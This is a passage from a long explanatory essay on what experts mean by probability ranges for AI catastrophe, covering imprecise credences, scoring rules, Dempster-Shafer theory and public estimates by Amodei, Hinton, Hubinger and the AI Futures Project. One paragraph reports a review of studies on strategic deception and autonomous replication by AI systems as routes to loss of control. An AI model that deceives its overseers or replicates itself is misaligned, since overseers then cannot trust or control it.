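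The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports some precise credence, and that people may have imprecise ones only because finding the right number is too hard. This difficulty probably does explain the imprecise credences of some AI experts, who have a great deal to read and no formula for combining it. But some evidence is simple and still doesn't seem to support a precise credence. The encyclopedia repeats an example of Elga's in which a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Even with a year to think, it's hard to see how we would calculate the probability that the next object is toothpaste.

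The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote that a precise judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" when the evidence doesn't settle it. Even if we treat all the possibilities equally to avoid an arbitrary choice, we still have to choose how to describe them.

Suppose the expert thinks the move from human-level AI to far more capable systems will take between one and ten years, and has no idea where in that span it will fall. They give catastrophe a 25 percent chance if the move takes less than two years and a 10 percent chance if it takes longer. They could spread their credence evenly over the number of years. Or they could spread it evenly over the speed, meaning the fraction of the journey covered per year, which runs from 0.1 to 1:

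| What the expert spreads evenly | Chance of less than two years | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Number of years | 11% | 11.7% |
| Speed per year | 56% | 18.3% |

Time and speed describe the same fact, so a person who knows nothing about one knows nothing about the other. Yet the two calculations give results on opposite sides of 15 percent, the point at which the safeguard breaks even. Climate scientists face the same problem with ice in clouds, where they can describe one process by how long the ice stays up or how fast it falls.

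In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022), Seamus Bradley holds that a rational credence shouldn't change when somebody merely describes the situation differently. One of his central arguments for credal sets is that imprecise credences meet this standard better than precise ones. If two descriptions lead to estimates of 11.7 and 18.3 percent, a credal set can include both, so the expert doesn't have to prefer one description to the other.

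A critic can object that the expert would name a number if somebody insisted, and that ignoring this number probably throws away some information. Kaplan replies that giving a number under pressure doesn't mean having a reason for it. If an expert says "17" because an interviewer won't accept a range, the answer is evidence about the expert's hunch. If the expert's hunches have been good in the past, it might justify narrowing the range a little, but not replacing it with 17.

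Followers of de Finetti could also argue that an expert can rationally pick 12 percent without support for that choice, as long as the expert's credences are coherent. This view is hard to refute as a theory of rational belief.

But a government that consults an expert wants to know what the evidence supports. If the evidence allows anything from 10 to 25 percent and the expert has freely chosen 12, the government would be better off knowing the range.

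### Why the ends are no more exact than a point

An expert whose evidence can't justify choosing 17.5 percent over 17 can't justify starting a range of 10 to 25 percent at 10 instead of 9 or 11 either, so a credal set seems to replace one arbitrary number with two. We could represent uncertainty about the ends with a set of credal sets, but that would have exact ends too. Williamson calls this regress the "uncertainty escalator" and thinks we should stop at a single probability.

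Defenders usually answer that the expert's belief is vague and that the set is only a model of it. "Tall" has no exact lower limit, but some people are definitely tall and others definitely aren't. Similarly, the expert may be sure that 15 percent is a reasonable probability and that 2 and 60 percent are not, without being sure about 9 or 11. The encyclopedia adds that a model should be only as complicated as its use requires. For example, we can ignore the moon when calculating the path of a cannonball, but not when predicting the tides.

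This answer works well for the safeguard that breaks even at 15 percent, because 15 is well inside the set whether the set starts at 9 or 11. It fails for a safeguard that breaks even at 10 percent, because buying is better under every function in the set if the set starts at 11, but not if it starts at 9.

Someone with a precise credence can also defend 17.5 percent as just a rough model. But a single number implies a ranking of catastrophe against every possible lottery, including the many that the expert can't rank, whereas a set with slightly misplaced ends gets only the comparisons near those ends wrong.

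One richer model, from Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, uses several sets of probability functions and records how confident the person is in each. An expert might be fairly confident in "10 to 25 percent" and more confident in "5 to 40 percent". This describes a range with blurred ends better than a single set does, but the expert has to say where each set ends.

### Scoring a range for accuracy

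A more technical objection starts from accuracy. A *scoring rule* measures how close a probability came to the truth. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An expert whose credence is 14 percent expects to get their best score by saying 14 percent. A rule is *strictly proper* if, whatever an expert's credence, they expect a better score from stating it than from stating any other probability.

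Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule of this kind exists for imprecise credences, if the score has to be a single number. Schoenfield later gave a simpler version of the result. The difficulty is easy to see if we try to invent a rule. Here are three ways to give the imagined expert's credal set a Brier score, with a precise credence of 17.5 percent for comparison:

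| | Score if no catastrophe | Score if catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Precise credence of 17.5% | 0.031 | 0.681 |
| Set, scored by the average of its two ends | 0.036 | 0.686 |
| Set, scored by its least accurate member | 0.063 | 0.810 |
| Set, scored by its most accurate member | 0.010 | 0.563 |

If we score a set of credences by its members' average accuracy or by its least accurate member, the precise credence beats the set whatever happens, so an expert who cared only about accuracy should drop the set. The set does well if we score it by its most accurate member, but a set from 0 to 100 percent would then get a perfect score every time, so the rule would reward experts for giving uninformative ranges.

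Joyce believes that accuracy is what makes credences rational and that credences may be imprecise. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't hold both views.

A defender of imprecise credences could give up the first view, since the argument from evidence doesn't depend on it. But if matching the evidence doesn't bring a belief closer to the truth, it is harder to explain why beliefs should match the evidence. Jason Konek has instead proposed scoring rules designed for imprecise credences, which have to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. Ben Levinstein suggests that the problem arises only for beliefs that are definitely imprecise, not for those that are indeterminate. This would suit people who already treat the set as a rough model of a vague belief. The objection is serious,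 and none of these proposals has settled it.

The expert panel behind the slow and rapid scenarios scores its members by squared error, which encourages each of them to give a single number. We therefore can't tell from their answers whether they had a single number in mind.

### Best guesses that nobody has worked out

Someone asked for 17 percent of 23 percent may say "somewhere between 3 and 5 percent", though they could work out with a pencil that it is 3.9 percent. An AI expert could be in the same position if they have precise credences about each of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument but have never multiplied them. They would then be giving a range only because they hadn't done the calculation, and they would be wrong to defend it as the proper response to the evidence.

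Miranda uses "incompleteness" for cases where a person can't work out or express their probability precisely enough, and "indeterminacy" for cases where they have no preference between two bets but don't regard them as equivalent. Either can produce the same range. A range that remains after years of work might still shrink to a point after a few more.

But some ranges remain after the expert has done the arithmetic. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the expert gives the first a probability of 25 to 50 percent and the second, if the first happens, a probability of 40 to 50 percent. Multiplying the lower figures gives 10 percent and multiplying the higher ones gives 25. The result is still a range because the inputs were ranges. A critic would have to say that the expert also has an exact probability for each step, and it isn't clear what would justify that beyond the belief that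 all credences are precise.

If the government must decide today, it may not matter which expert it consults, since neither can give a best guess in time. If it can wait a month, the expert with unfinished arithmetic should use the month to finish it, while the other expert needs new evidence.

### What "10 to 25 percent" commits the expert to

An expert who means the range as an imprecise credence is saying that a catastrophe is more likely than a 9 percent event and less likely than a 26 percent one. A journalist who reports the midpoint, 17.5 percent, as the expert's view has misquoted them, because they haven't said that a catastrophe is about as likely as a 17.5 percent event.

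For the 15-unit safeguard, the expected gain from buying runs from a loss of 5 units, at 10 percent, to a gain of 10, at 25 percent. The expert can't say whether buying is better than not buying, and doesn't think the two are equally good. A small discount doesn't change this. If the cost falls from 15 units to 14, an expert with a credence of exactly 15 percent goes from indifferent to in favour, but this expert still has no ranking. At a cost of 10 units or less, no function in the set favours not buying, and at 25 or more, none favours buying. Between those costs, the government needs another decision rule or reasons other than expected utility.

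Strong enough new evidence could also settle the question. The usual method is to update every function in the set separately. Evidence that is 1.1 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't would move the range only to about 11 to 27 percent. Raising the lower end to 15 percent would take evidence about 1.6 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and lowering the upper end to 15 percent would take evidence about 1.9 times as likely if one isn't. The expert has no best guess, but can still tell the government that it would take somewhat weaker evidence to justify the safeguard than to rule it out.

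## A range as the gap between evidence for and evidence against

In the last reading, "between 10 and 25 percent" means that 10 percent of the weight of evidence points to an AI catastrophe, 75 percent points against it, and 15 percent supports neither side. This reading comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed into a theory of evidence in 1976. Lohn recommends it for AI risk.

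### Belief and Plausibility

The player has seen three of the six sides of Lohn's die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At least two are blank, so the Belief in not rolling a star is 2/6. *Plausibility* is one minus the Belief in the opposite, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides.

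For a yes-or-no question, Lohn writes the weights as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is certainty in catastrophe, N is certainty in no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and:

Belief = C  Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the imagined expert's is [0.10, 0.75, 0.15].

A low Belief in a claim, unlike a low probability, doesn't imply a high Belief in its opposite. Suppose a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That gives a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation isn't evidence either way. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2015) gives the example of a crime on an island that one of the islanders must have committed, with no evidence about any particular person. The Belief that an islander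 did it is 1, and the Belief in each islander's guilt is 0. Ordinary probabilities can't represent this, because the islanders' individual probabilities would have to add up to 1.

### One probability, many triplets

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die this gives 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides. But many triplets give the same probability. For example, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25 percent. An expert with the first triplet thinks there is nothing left to find out, so the Plausibility of catastrophe is also 25 percent. An expert with the second has almost no evidence on either side, so the Plausibility is 99.7 percent.

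In the 2023 debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters, the two groups' first medians differed by a factor of about 250. Lohn shows that the sceptics could have had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives 0.1 percent, and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 25 percent. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much anybody knows.

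Lohn doesn't think this is what happened. The concerned group was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow, so the two groups probably differed in both C and N. Nobody asked them, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from ignorance.

### Converting a triplet into a probability

Using the formula C / (C + N) means assuming that the unknown part resembles the known part. That's reasonable for the die if the player saw three sides at random. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it means applying the ratio found in 0.4 percent of the weight to the other 99.6 percent. If 0.001 of the weight moved from ignorance to catastrophe, the probability would rise from 25 to 40 percent. With complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

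Lohn adds in a footnote that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior, which means starting at a probability of 50 percent. But someone who starts there and learns almost nothing should stay near 50 percent, not fall to 25.

*The intersection probability* (Cuzzolin, 2022) reviews several other conversions. One, from Philippe Smets, splits the ignorance evenly between the possible outcomes. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) explains that we should treat outcomes as equally likely if we know nothing that favours one over another. Cobb and Shenoy, in *On the plausibility transformation method for translating belief function models*, prefer to divide each outcome's Plausibility by the sum of all the Plausibilities, which they think fits the theory better.

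| Conversion | Die | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | Imagined expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the ignorance | 33.3% | 25% | 11.8% |
| Split the ignorance evenly | 41.7% | 49.9% | 17.5% |
| Compare Plausibilities | 44.4% | 49.95% | 21.7% |

The 15-unit safeguard breaks even at 15 percent, so the government would reject it under Lohn's formula and buy it under either of the others. An even split also narrows the gap between sceptics and concerned forecasters from 250-fold to about twofold, because the two triplets that gave 0.1 and 25 percent now give about 25 and 50 percent.

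Like the earlier even spread over years and speeds, an even split depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose the imagined expert counts extinction and permanent disempowerment separately, and the ignorance covers both of them as well as "no catastrophe". Then two-thirds of the ignorance goes to catastrophe, and the answer becomes 20 percent. The evidence alone doesn't determine how to convert the range into a single probability, so an analyst who converts it should say what the method assumes about the unknown part.

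### Combining two experts

Lohn imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in catastrophe. To combine their views, an analyst must first decide what the other 85 and 80 percent mean. If the experts are certain that the rest of the weight counts against catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The next step is to multiply the weights:

| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.20) | Second expert: no catastrophe (0.80) |
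|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 (conflict) |
| First expert: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. *Dempster's rule* discards it and scales up what remains, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. Because neither expert admitted any ignorance, the Plausibility is also 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

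If the experts meant the rest of the weight as ignorance, their estimates don't conflict, and both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. Lohn also considers an analyst who keeps the first interpretation but thinks each expert is only 30 percent reliable. The Belief is then about 0.08 and the Plausibility just under 0.6 under either rule. So "15 percent" and "20 percent" can produce a combined Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending mostly on whether the experts meant the remaining weight as evidence against catastrophe or as ignorance, which neither has said.

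The 0.042 is lower than either expert's figure because, when there is no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same result as multiplying the experts' odds from a starting point of 50 percent. It therefore counts each expert's figure as evidence against catastrophe, even if both experts started lower and became more worried, as in the earlier pooling example. The rule is suitable only for combining evidence, but an expert's p(doom) usually also includes a starting opinion.

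Under Dempster's rule, if two experts both say 25 percent, with no ignorance, their combined estimate is 10 percent. *Is Shafer General Bayes?* (2013) also calls it worrying that combining two identical distributions can give a different one. Kerkvliet and Meester keep the idea of Belief but reject Dempster's rule, because they think it confuses independent evidence with independent events. Yager's rule has a similar fault. If both experts hold [0.15, 0.85, 0], the combined estimate has 25.5 percent ignorance, although the experts agree and neither reported any.

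Both rules also assume that the sources are independent. Sentz and Ferson (2002) write in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* that how to establish independence is an important philosophical question. AI experts read the same papers and one another's forecasts, so they are rarely independent. When experts have interpreted the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests a version of logarithmic pooling instead.

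### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule is an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, which Sentz and Ferson repeat. One doctor thinks a patient has a 99 percent chance of meningitis and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. Another thinks the chances are 99 percent for concussion and 1 percent for a brain tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

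Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the way Zadeh set up the problem. The first doctor completely rules out concussion and the second meningitis, so if both are right, only a tumour is left. *Zadeh Example*, a page of software documentation, models the case as a small network and gets a realistic answer from the same rule. A simpler repair is to allow each doctor a 10 percent chance of being unreliable. The rule then gives meningitis and concussion a Belief of 47 percent each and the tumour 1 percent.

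This is a good defence of the rule, but it requires the analyst to notice the problem and estimate how reliable each source is, which is difficult with AI experts. Suppose one expert is 99 percent certain of catastrophe and 1 percent certain there won't be one, while another is completely certain there won't be one. Dempster's rule gives the same result as the second expert's estimate alone. Yager's gives [0, 0.01, 0.99], where the 0.99 is belief assigned to neither outcome, which at least shows that the experts almost completely disagree.

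### Pearl's objection

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl (1990) objects to using Belief for decisions at all. He interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. A technician repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to prove it faulty, and a government likewise wants to know how likely a catastrophe is.

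Pearl illustrates the difference with a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right, so Paul has a 50 percent chance of winning whichever sandwich it is. But his *Belief* that he will win is 0, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. If Mary tells Paul which sandwich she made, his Belief rises to 1/2 in either case, because one side of the coin would now guarantee a win.

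A precise credence can't change like this, because it must equal the average of the credences a person expects to have later. Someone who acted on Belief might pay to find out what was in the sandwich, although the answer couldn't affect the chance of winning. Similarly, a government might pay for a study that would raise its Belief in catastrophe whatever the result.

In *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992) reply to critics of Dempster-Shafer theory by arguing that it can be understood as ordinary probability, with intervals to represent ignorance. Another reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepts Pearl's argument under his assumptions, but doubts that the meaning of a belief value must never depend on how it was calculated. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* shows that this reply did little to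 reassure him.

Pearl's objection is much weaker if people use Belief only to report evidence. Lohn quotes his praise of the theory as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", though Pearl adds that the available methods of combining evidence can't make use of this richness. He also observes that someone who says "I think it's true but I'm only 20 percent sure" expects listeners to become *more* confident. He translates evidence that supports a claim to degree *p* as multiplying the odds by 1/(1 − *p*). If an expert's "25 percent" is a Belief, a listener who starts at 5 percent should move to only 6.6 percent. Lohn suspects that some people who give a p(doom) may really be stating a Belief.

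### Where Belief differs from lower probability

For a single yes-or-no question, Belief and Plausibility look exactly like the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set. If all the weight the imagined expert left uncommitted went to "no catastrophe", the probability of catastrophe would be 10 percent, and if it all went to "catastrophe", it would be 25 percent. Kerkvliet and Meester explain that, in general, Belief is the smallest probability we can get by dividing each weight among the outcomes it covers.

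But some credal sets don't correspond to any Belief function. Pearl gives the example of three events, exactly one of which will happen, where all we know is that none has a probability above 1/2. The events could be three companies each winning the race to build the first superintelligence. Each company has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1/2, so each pair of companies has a lower probability of 1/2. A Belief function would have to give no weight to any single company and a weight of 1/2 to each of the three pairs, which adds up to 1.5, but the weights can't total more than 1.

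The two theories can also give different results when updated on new evidence. In another of Pearl's examples, a court has found one of three prisoners guilty, and each is equally likely to be guilty. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the others who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the third prisoner is guilty, the jailer had to name the second. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. Updating every member of the credal set gives a range of 0 to 1/2 for the first prisoner's probability of guilt. Dempster's rule makes both Belief and Plausibility exactly 1/2, which closes the gap between them even though nobody has learned anything about how the jailer chooses.

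An expert who has used Dempster's rule may therefore know less than a narrow range suggests. But updating a whole credal set has the opposite weakness. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that without prior information, this method can't narrow the range, however strong the data. Dempster's rule can start from complete ignorance. Lohn warns that after analysts combine conflicting sources, they can't always treat Belief and Plausibility as bounds on a probability.

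### Asking experts about the evidence

Lohn wants officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The imagined expert would answer "10 percent" and "75 percent".

The answers may be no more reliable than a p(doom). Lohn admits that both methods "attempt to quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. But people may find it easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true, as with witnesses in court. Nobody has tested which method works better for AI risk.

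Two questions are easy to ask, but a detailed argument needs many more. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a Dempster-Shafer method for structured safety arguments. If one step of an argument draws a conclusion from three basic claims, the user must supply 15 inputs: two ratings for each claim, two figures for how each claim affects the conclusion, two more for the claims' joint effect, and a choice of how to combine them.

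Reviewers can also grade evidence without numbers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole property and would apply outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on evidence from systems released up to mid-2025. "Weakly" mainly reflects flaws in the studies, not evidence that the systems were safe, so in a triplet it would appear as a high I rather than a high N.

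Uuk and colleagues say that their "plausibility" isn't a probability. It also differs from Dempster-Shafer Plausibility. On their scale, a claim backed by a seriously flawed study is only "speculative", whereas in Dempster-Shafer theory a claim with no evidence on either side has a Plausibility of 100 percent.

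## How to tell which meaning an expert intends

An official who hears "between 10 and 25 percent" can ask the expert which of these kinds of range they mean. If the expert isn't available, the rest of the statement often narrows the possibilities.

### Six questions to ask

1. *Would you give one number if somebody scored you on it?* An expert who was quoting two camps of colleagues can give their own figure, and one with a distribution can give its mean. One with an imprecise credence can only pick a number. To tell a pick from a belief, ask whether they'd object if you wrote down 14 instead of 17.5. Real scoring wouldn't tell you much, because under the Brier score someone with a credence of 17.5 percent expects to lose only 0.035², or about 0.001, by saying 14.

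2. *What would move you to the low end, or to the high end?* An expert with second-order uncertainty can name possible findings and say how likely each one is. Suppose they think a month's study has a one-in-five chance of taking them to 25 percent and would otherwise take them to 10. Their credence should then be 13 percent. If they answered the previous question with "20", at least one of the answers is noisy.

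3. *Does a slightly better lottery settle which is more likely?* This is the sweetening test. Lotteries with a 12 and a 22 percent chance of winning are far enough apart to show whether the expert has a ranking at all.

4. *Do you give the same figure as "1 in X"?* "10 to 25 percent" should become "1 in 10 to 1 in 4". If it becomes "1 in 500", the answer depends heavily on the format. It's best to wait a few days before asking, because anyone who remembers the percentages can convert them.

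5. *Is the range conditional on a policy or a pace of progress?* If it is, ask for the probability of each condition too. This question also uncovers conditions that the expert never stated. One person's p(doom) may assume that governments do nothing new, while another's already allows for the laws they expect.

6. *How strong is the evidence for a catastrophe, and how strong is the evidence against it?* Answers of 10 and 75 percent indicate a gap in the evidence. Answers that add up to 100 leave no gap.

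The answers to expect are:

| | Spread across people or scenarios | Noise | Second-order uncertainty | Imprecise credence | Evidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number? | Yes, their own | Yes, but it varies | Yes, the mean | Only an arbitrary pick | Only after converting the weights |
| What would move you? | Joining the other camp, or learning the scenario | Rewording the question | Findings, with probabilities | Findings, without probabilities | Evidence that fills the gap |
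| Lotteries at 12% and 22%? | Ranks both | Ranks both, not always the same way | Ranks both | Ranks neither | Ranks neither before converting |
| Same as "1 in X"? | Yes | Often not | Yes | Yes, as a range | Yes |
| Conditional? | Yes, if it covers scenarios | No | No | No | No |
| Evidence for and against? | Differs by person or scenario | No stable answer | Enough to weight the possibilities | Thin, vague or conflicting | 10% and 75% |

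These predictions come from the theories, not from trials with AI experts. Real answers will also be messier, because one person can have several kinds of range at once. An expert might give 10 percent for slow progress and "20 to 30 percent, I can't say" for fast progress. It therefore makes sense to ask about conditions first, then ask the other questions separately for each scenario.

### Amodei's range and his later single figure

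Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given several figures. In July 2023 Fortune (2023) quoted him as guessing that things would go really well, but with a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". His best-known range, also from 2023, is 10 to 25 percent. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

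On 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but things could go really badly without humanity being destroyed. Neither Amodei's estimates nor Axios' definition includes a deadline.

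Amodei presented the 2023 figure as his own guess, so he wasn't summarising a disagreement among colleagues. The percentages in his 2025 answer, 25 and 75, add up to 100, so none of the probability is left unassigned to reflect an evidence gap. The answer also has no separate share for a mediocre future, which suggests he was sorting outcomes into two broad groups. Offering only two groups can itself push an estimate towards 50 percent.

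It's harder to tell how the 25 percent relates to the earlier range. If "10 to 25 percent" was a distribution with any weight below its top end, its mean was below 25, so Amodei may have become more worried or meant a broader outcome in 2025. He may also have had an imprecise credence all along and picked the top end when somebody pressed him for a number. Asking him why he went from a range to 25 percent would help separate these explanations. The difference matters for the 15-unit safeguard, which is worth buying at 25 percent but may not be if the probability is anywhere from 10 to 25.

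### Hinton's "wild guess"

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10 to 20 percent. Scribner reports that he also said anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", a remark Harford quotes. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton added that it would be silly to say 1 percent. He also said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thought it might be ten years or less.

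In October Hinton gave the Guardian a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports that he said he gave the figure to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

These remarks suggest that Hinton doesn't have a carefully weighted distribution, since anyone who had one would know how to give a sensible estimate. They fit an imprecise credence well, because he rules out 1 percent, finds 10 percent acceptable and doesn't claim that the evidence supports a specific number. But "gut feeling", another phrase he used on CNN, also fits noise around a precise hunch. To tell which he means, we could ask him whether extinction is more or less likely than winning a lottery with a 12 percent chance, then ask the same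 about one with an 18 percent chance.

The time periods also suggest that the figures are rough. The BBC's presenter asked about an estimate for the next ten years, while the Guardian figure covers several decades. If Hinton puts the risk over the next decade at 10 percent, then 10 percent can be right for several decades only if there is no risk after the first ten years.

The exact figures matter little for his purpose, because 10 percent is already far too high for a car journey. He effectively means "at least 10 percent", which is enough to justify a cheap safeguard but not the 15-unit one.

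### Hubinger's bound

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction, Hubinger posted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post.

This is more specific than Amodei's statements because it includes both an outcome (everybody dies) and a deadline (about 2036). "I personally" also shows that the figure is Hubinger's own estimate rather than a range of views among Anthropic's staff. But the word "it" is slightly ambiguous. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI “could kill all humans”*, uses "could", which taken literally gives the probability that AI will be *able* to kill everyone. In *Please stop quantifying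 your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) interprets the figure as the probability that AI does kill everyone, which is almost certainly what Hubinger meant.

As a bound, Hubinger's figure rules out only credences of 10 percent or less, and it could describe either a precise credence or a credal set. If the loss would be 100 units, a safeguard that prevents it is worth buying at 10 units, but we can't tell whether it is worth buying at 15. We also can't average the bound with other people's estimates without first making up a specific number for it.

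People often treat a bound as a point when they repeat it. Shendruk's essay criticises careless use of such figures, but it calls this one "a one in ten chance" in one place and moves the deadline to 2030 in another. Its list of well-known p(doom)s puts Amodei's range beside ">0%" for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman's figure rules out only a zero chance of catastrophe.

The quickest way to learn more would be to ask Hubinger for one number. If he gave one readily and objected to changing it, he probably had a precise credence and chose the bound because 10 percent was enough to make the point.

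### The AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario "AI 2027", published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update gives a "35-65% chance" that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

The range therefore estimates how likely AI is to reach a certain capability, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. To estimate that risk, we'd need to multiply the range by the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. If that chance were one in five, early arrival would contribute 7 to 13 percentage points to the total risk.

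The post has six authors, so the sentence beginning "We also predict" could give either a joint estimate or a spread from the lowest of six individual estimates to the highest. The group's usual practice makes a spread more likely. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* presented a separate distribution for one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and tracked his and Eli Lifland's medians separately. Each such distribution gives one probability for arrival before 2028, so the range is a spread if the authors' individual probabilities run from about 35 to about 65 percent. A spread wouldn't give us the group's average, because it doesn't show how many authors are near each end.

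Other ranges in the same post are easier to interpret. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That range expresses uncertainty about a quantity. The post's main methods for predicting when AI will replace human AI researchers give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, which is a spread across models. The 35 to 65 percent range is different from both, so lumping all three together as "the uncertainty" would be a mistake.

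An estimate may also depend on an unstated condition. For example, the forecast for automated AI researchers assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the sentence about Top-Expert-Dominating AI omits this condition. It probably applies there too, and a government considering a slowdown would need to know whether it does.

The forecasts weren't very resilient. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given a less than 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress as much as the authors now think it has.

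### Estimates with decimals

Some people publish a p(doom) to a fraction of a percent, usually because they multiplied several probabilities. For example, if a forecaster gives four steps probabilities of 70, 60, 50 and 80 percent, each assuming the earlier steps happen, the product is 16.8 percent.

If this forecaster rounded each step to the nearest ten percentage points, the unrounded product could be anywhere from about 12 to 23 percent. The figure looks like a precise credence because the forecaster would clearly give one number if somebody scored them, but the decimal place comes from the calculation and doesn't indicate how good the inputs were. An expert who says "10 to 25 percent" may know just as much.

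### The dispute over giving numbers at all

Hubinger's post set off an argument about whether experts should state such probabilities in public. Gold objects that most people who hear "10%" from a company's head of alignment science will assume it's an expert estimate. Epidemiologists forecasting Covid had earlier outbreaks to study, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold therefore wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number. Shendruk describes p(doom) as a hunch expressed as a percentage.

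In *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called predictions of doom "hurtful". Huang also said of Hinton's figure that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it.

Defenders of p(doom) reply that someone who calls a risk "serious" also has some idea of how likely it is, but leaves listeners to guess it. In 1951, intelligence analysts agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" but meant different odds by it. Two AI researchers could likewise both call extinction "a real risk" when one means 0.1 percent and the other 20 percent, and even rough numbers would reveal that they disagree.

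The critics are right that a job title doesn't make a forecast accurate, and the forecasting tournament doesn't show whose long-run figures deserve trust. But that is a reason not to defer to a warning, whether it is given as a number or in words. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. The public may still mistake a personal judgment for a measurement, but speakers can make this less likely by saying which one they are giving, as Hinton did on CNN. The label needs to be in the same sentence as the figure, or people will repeat the figure without it.

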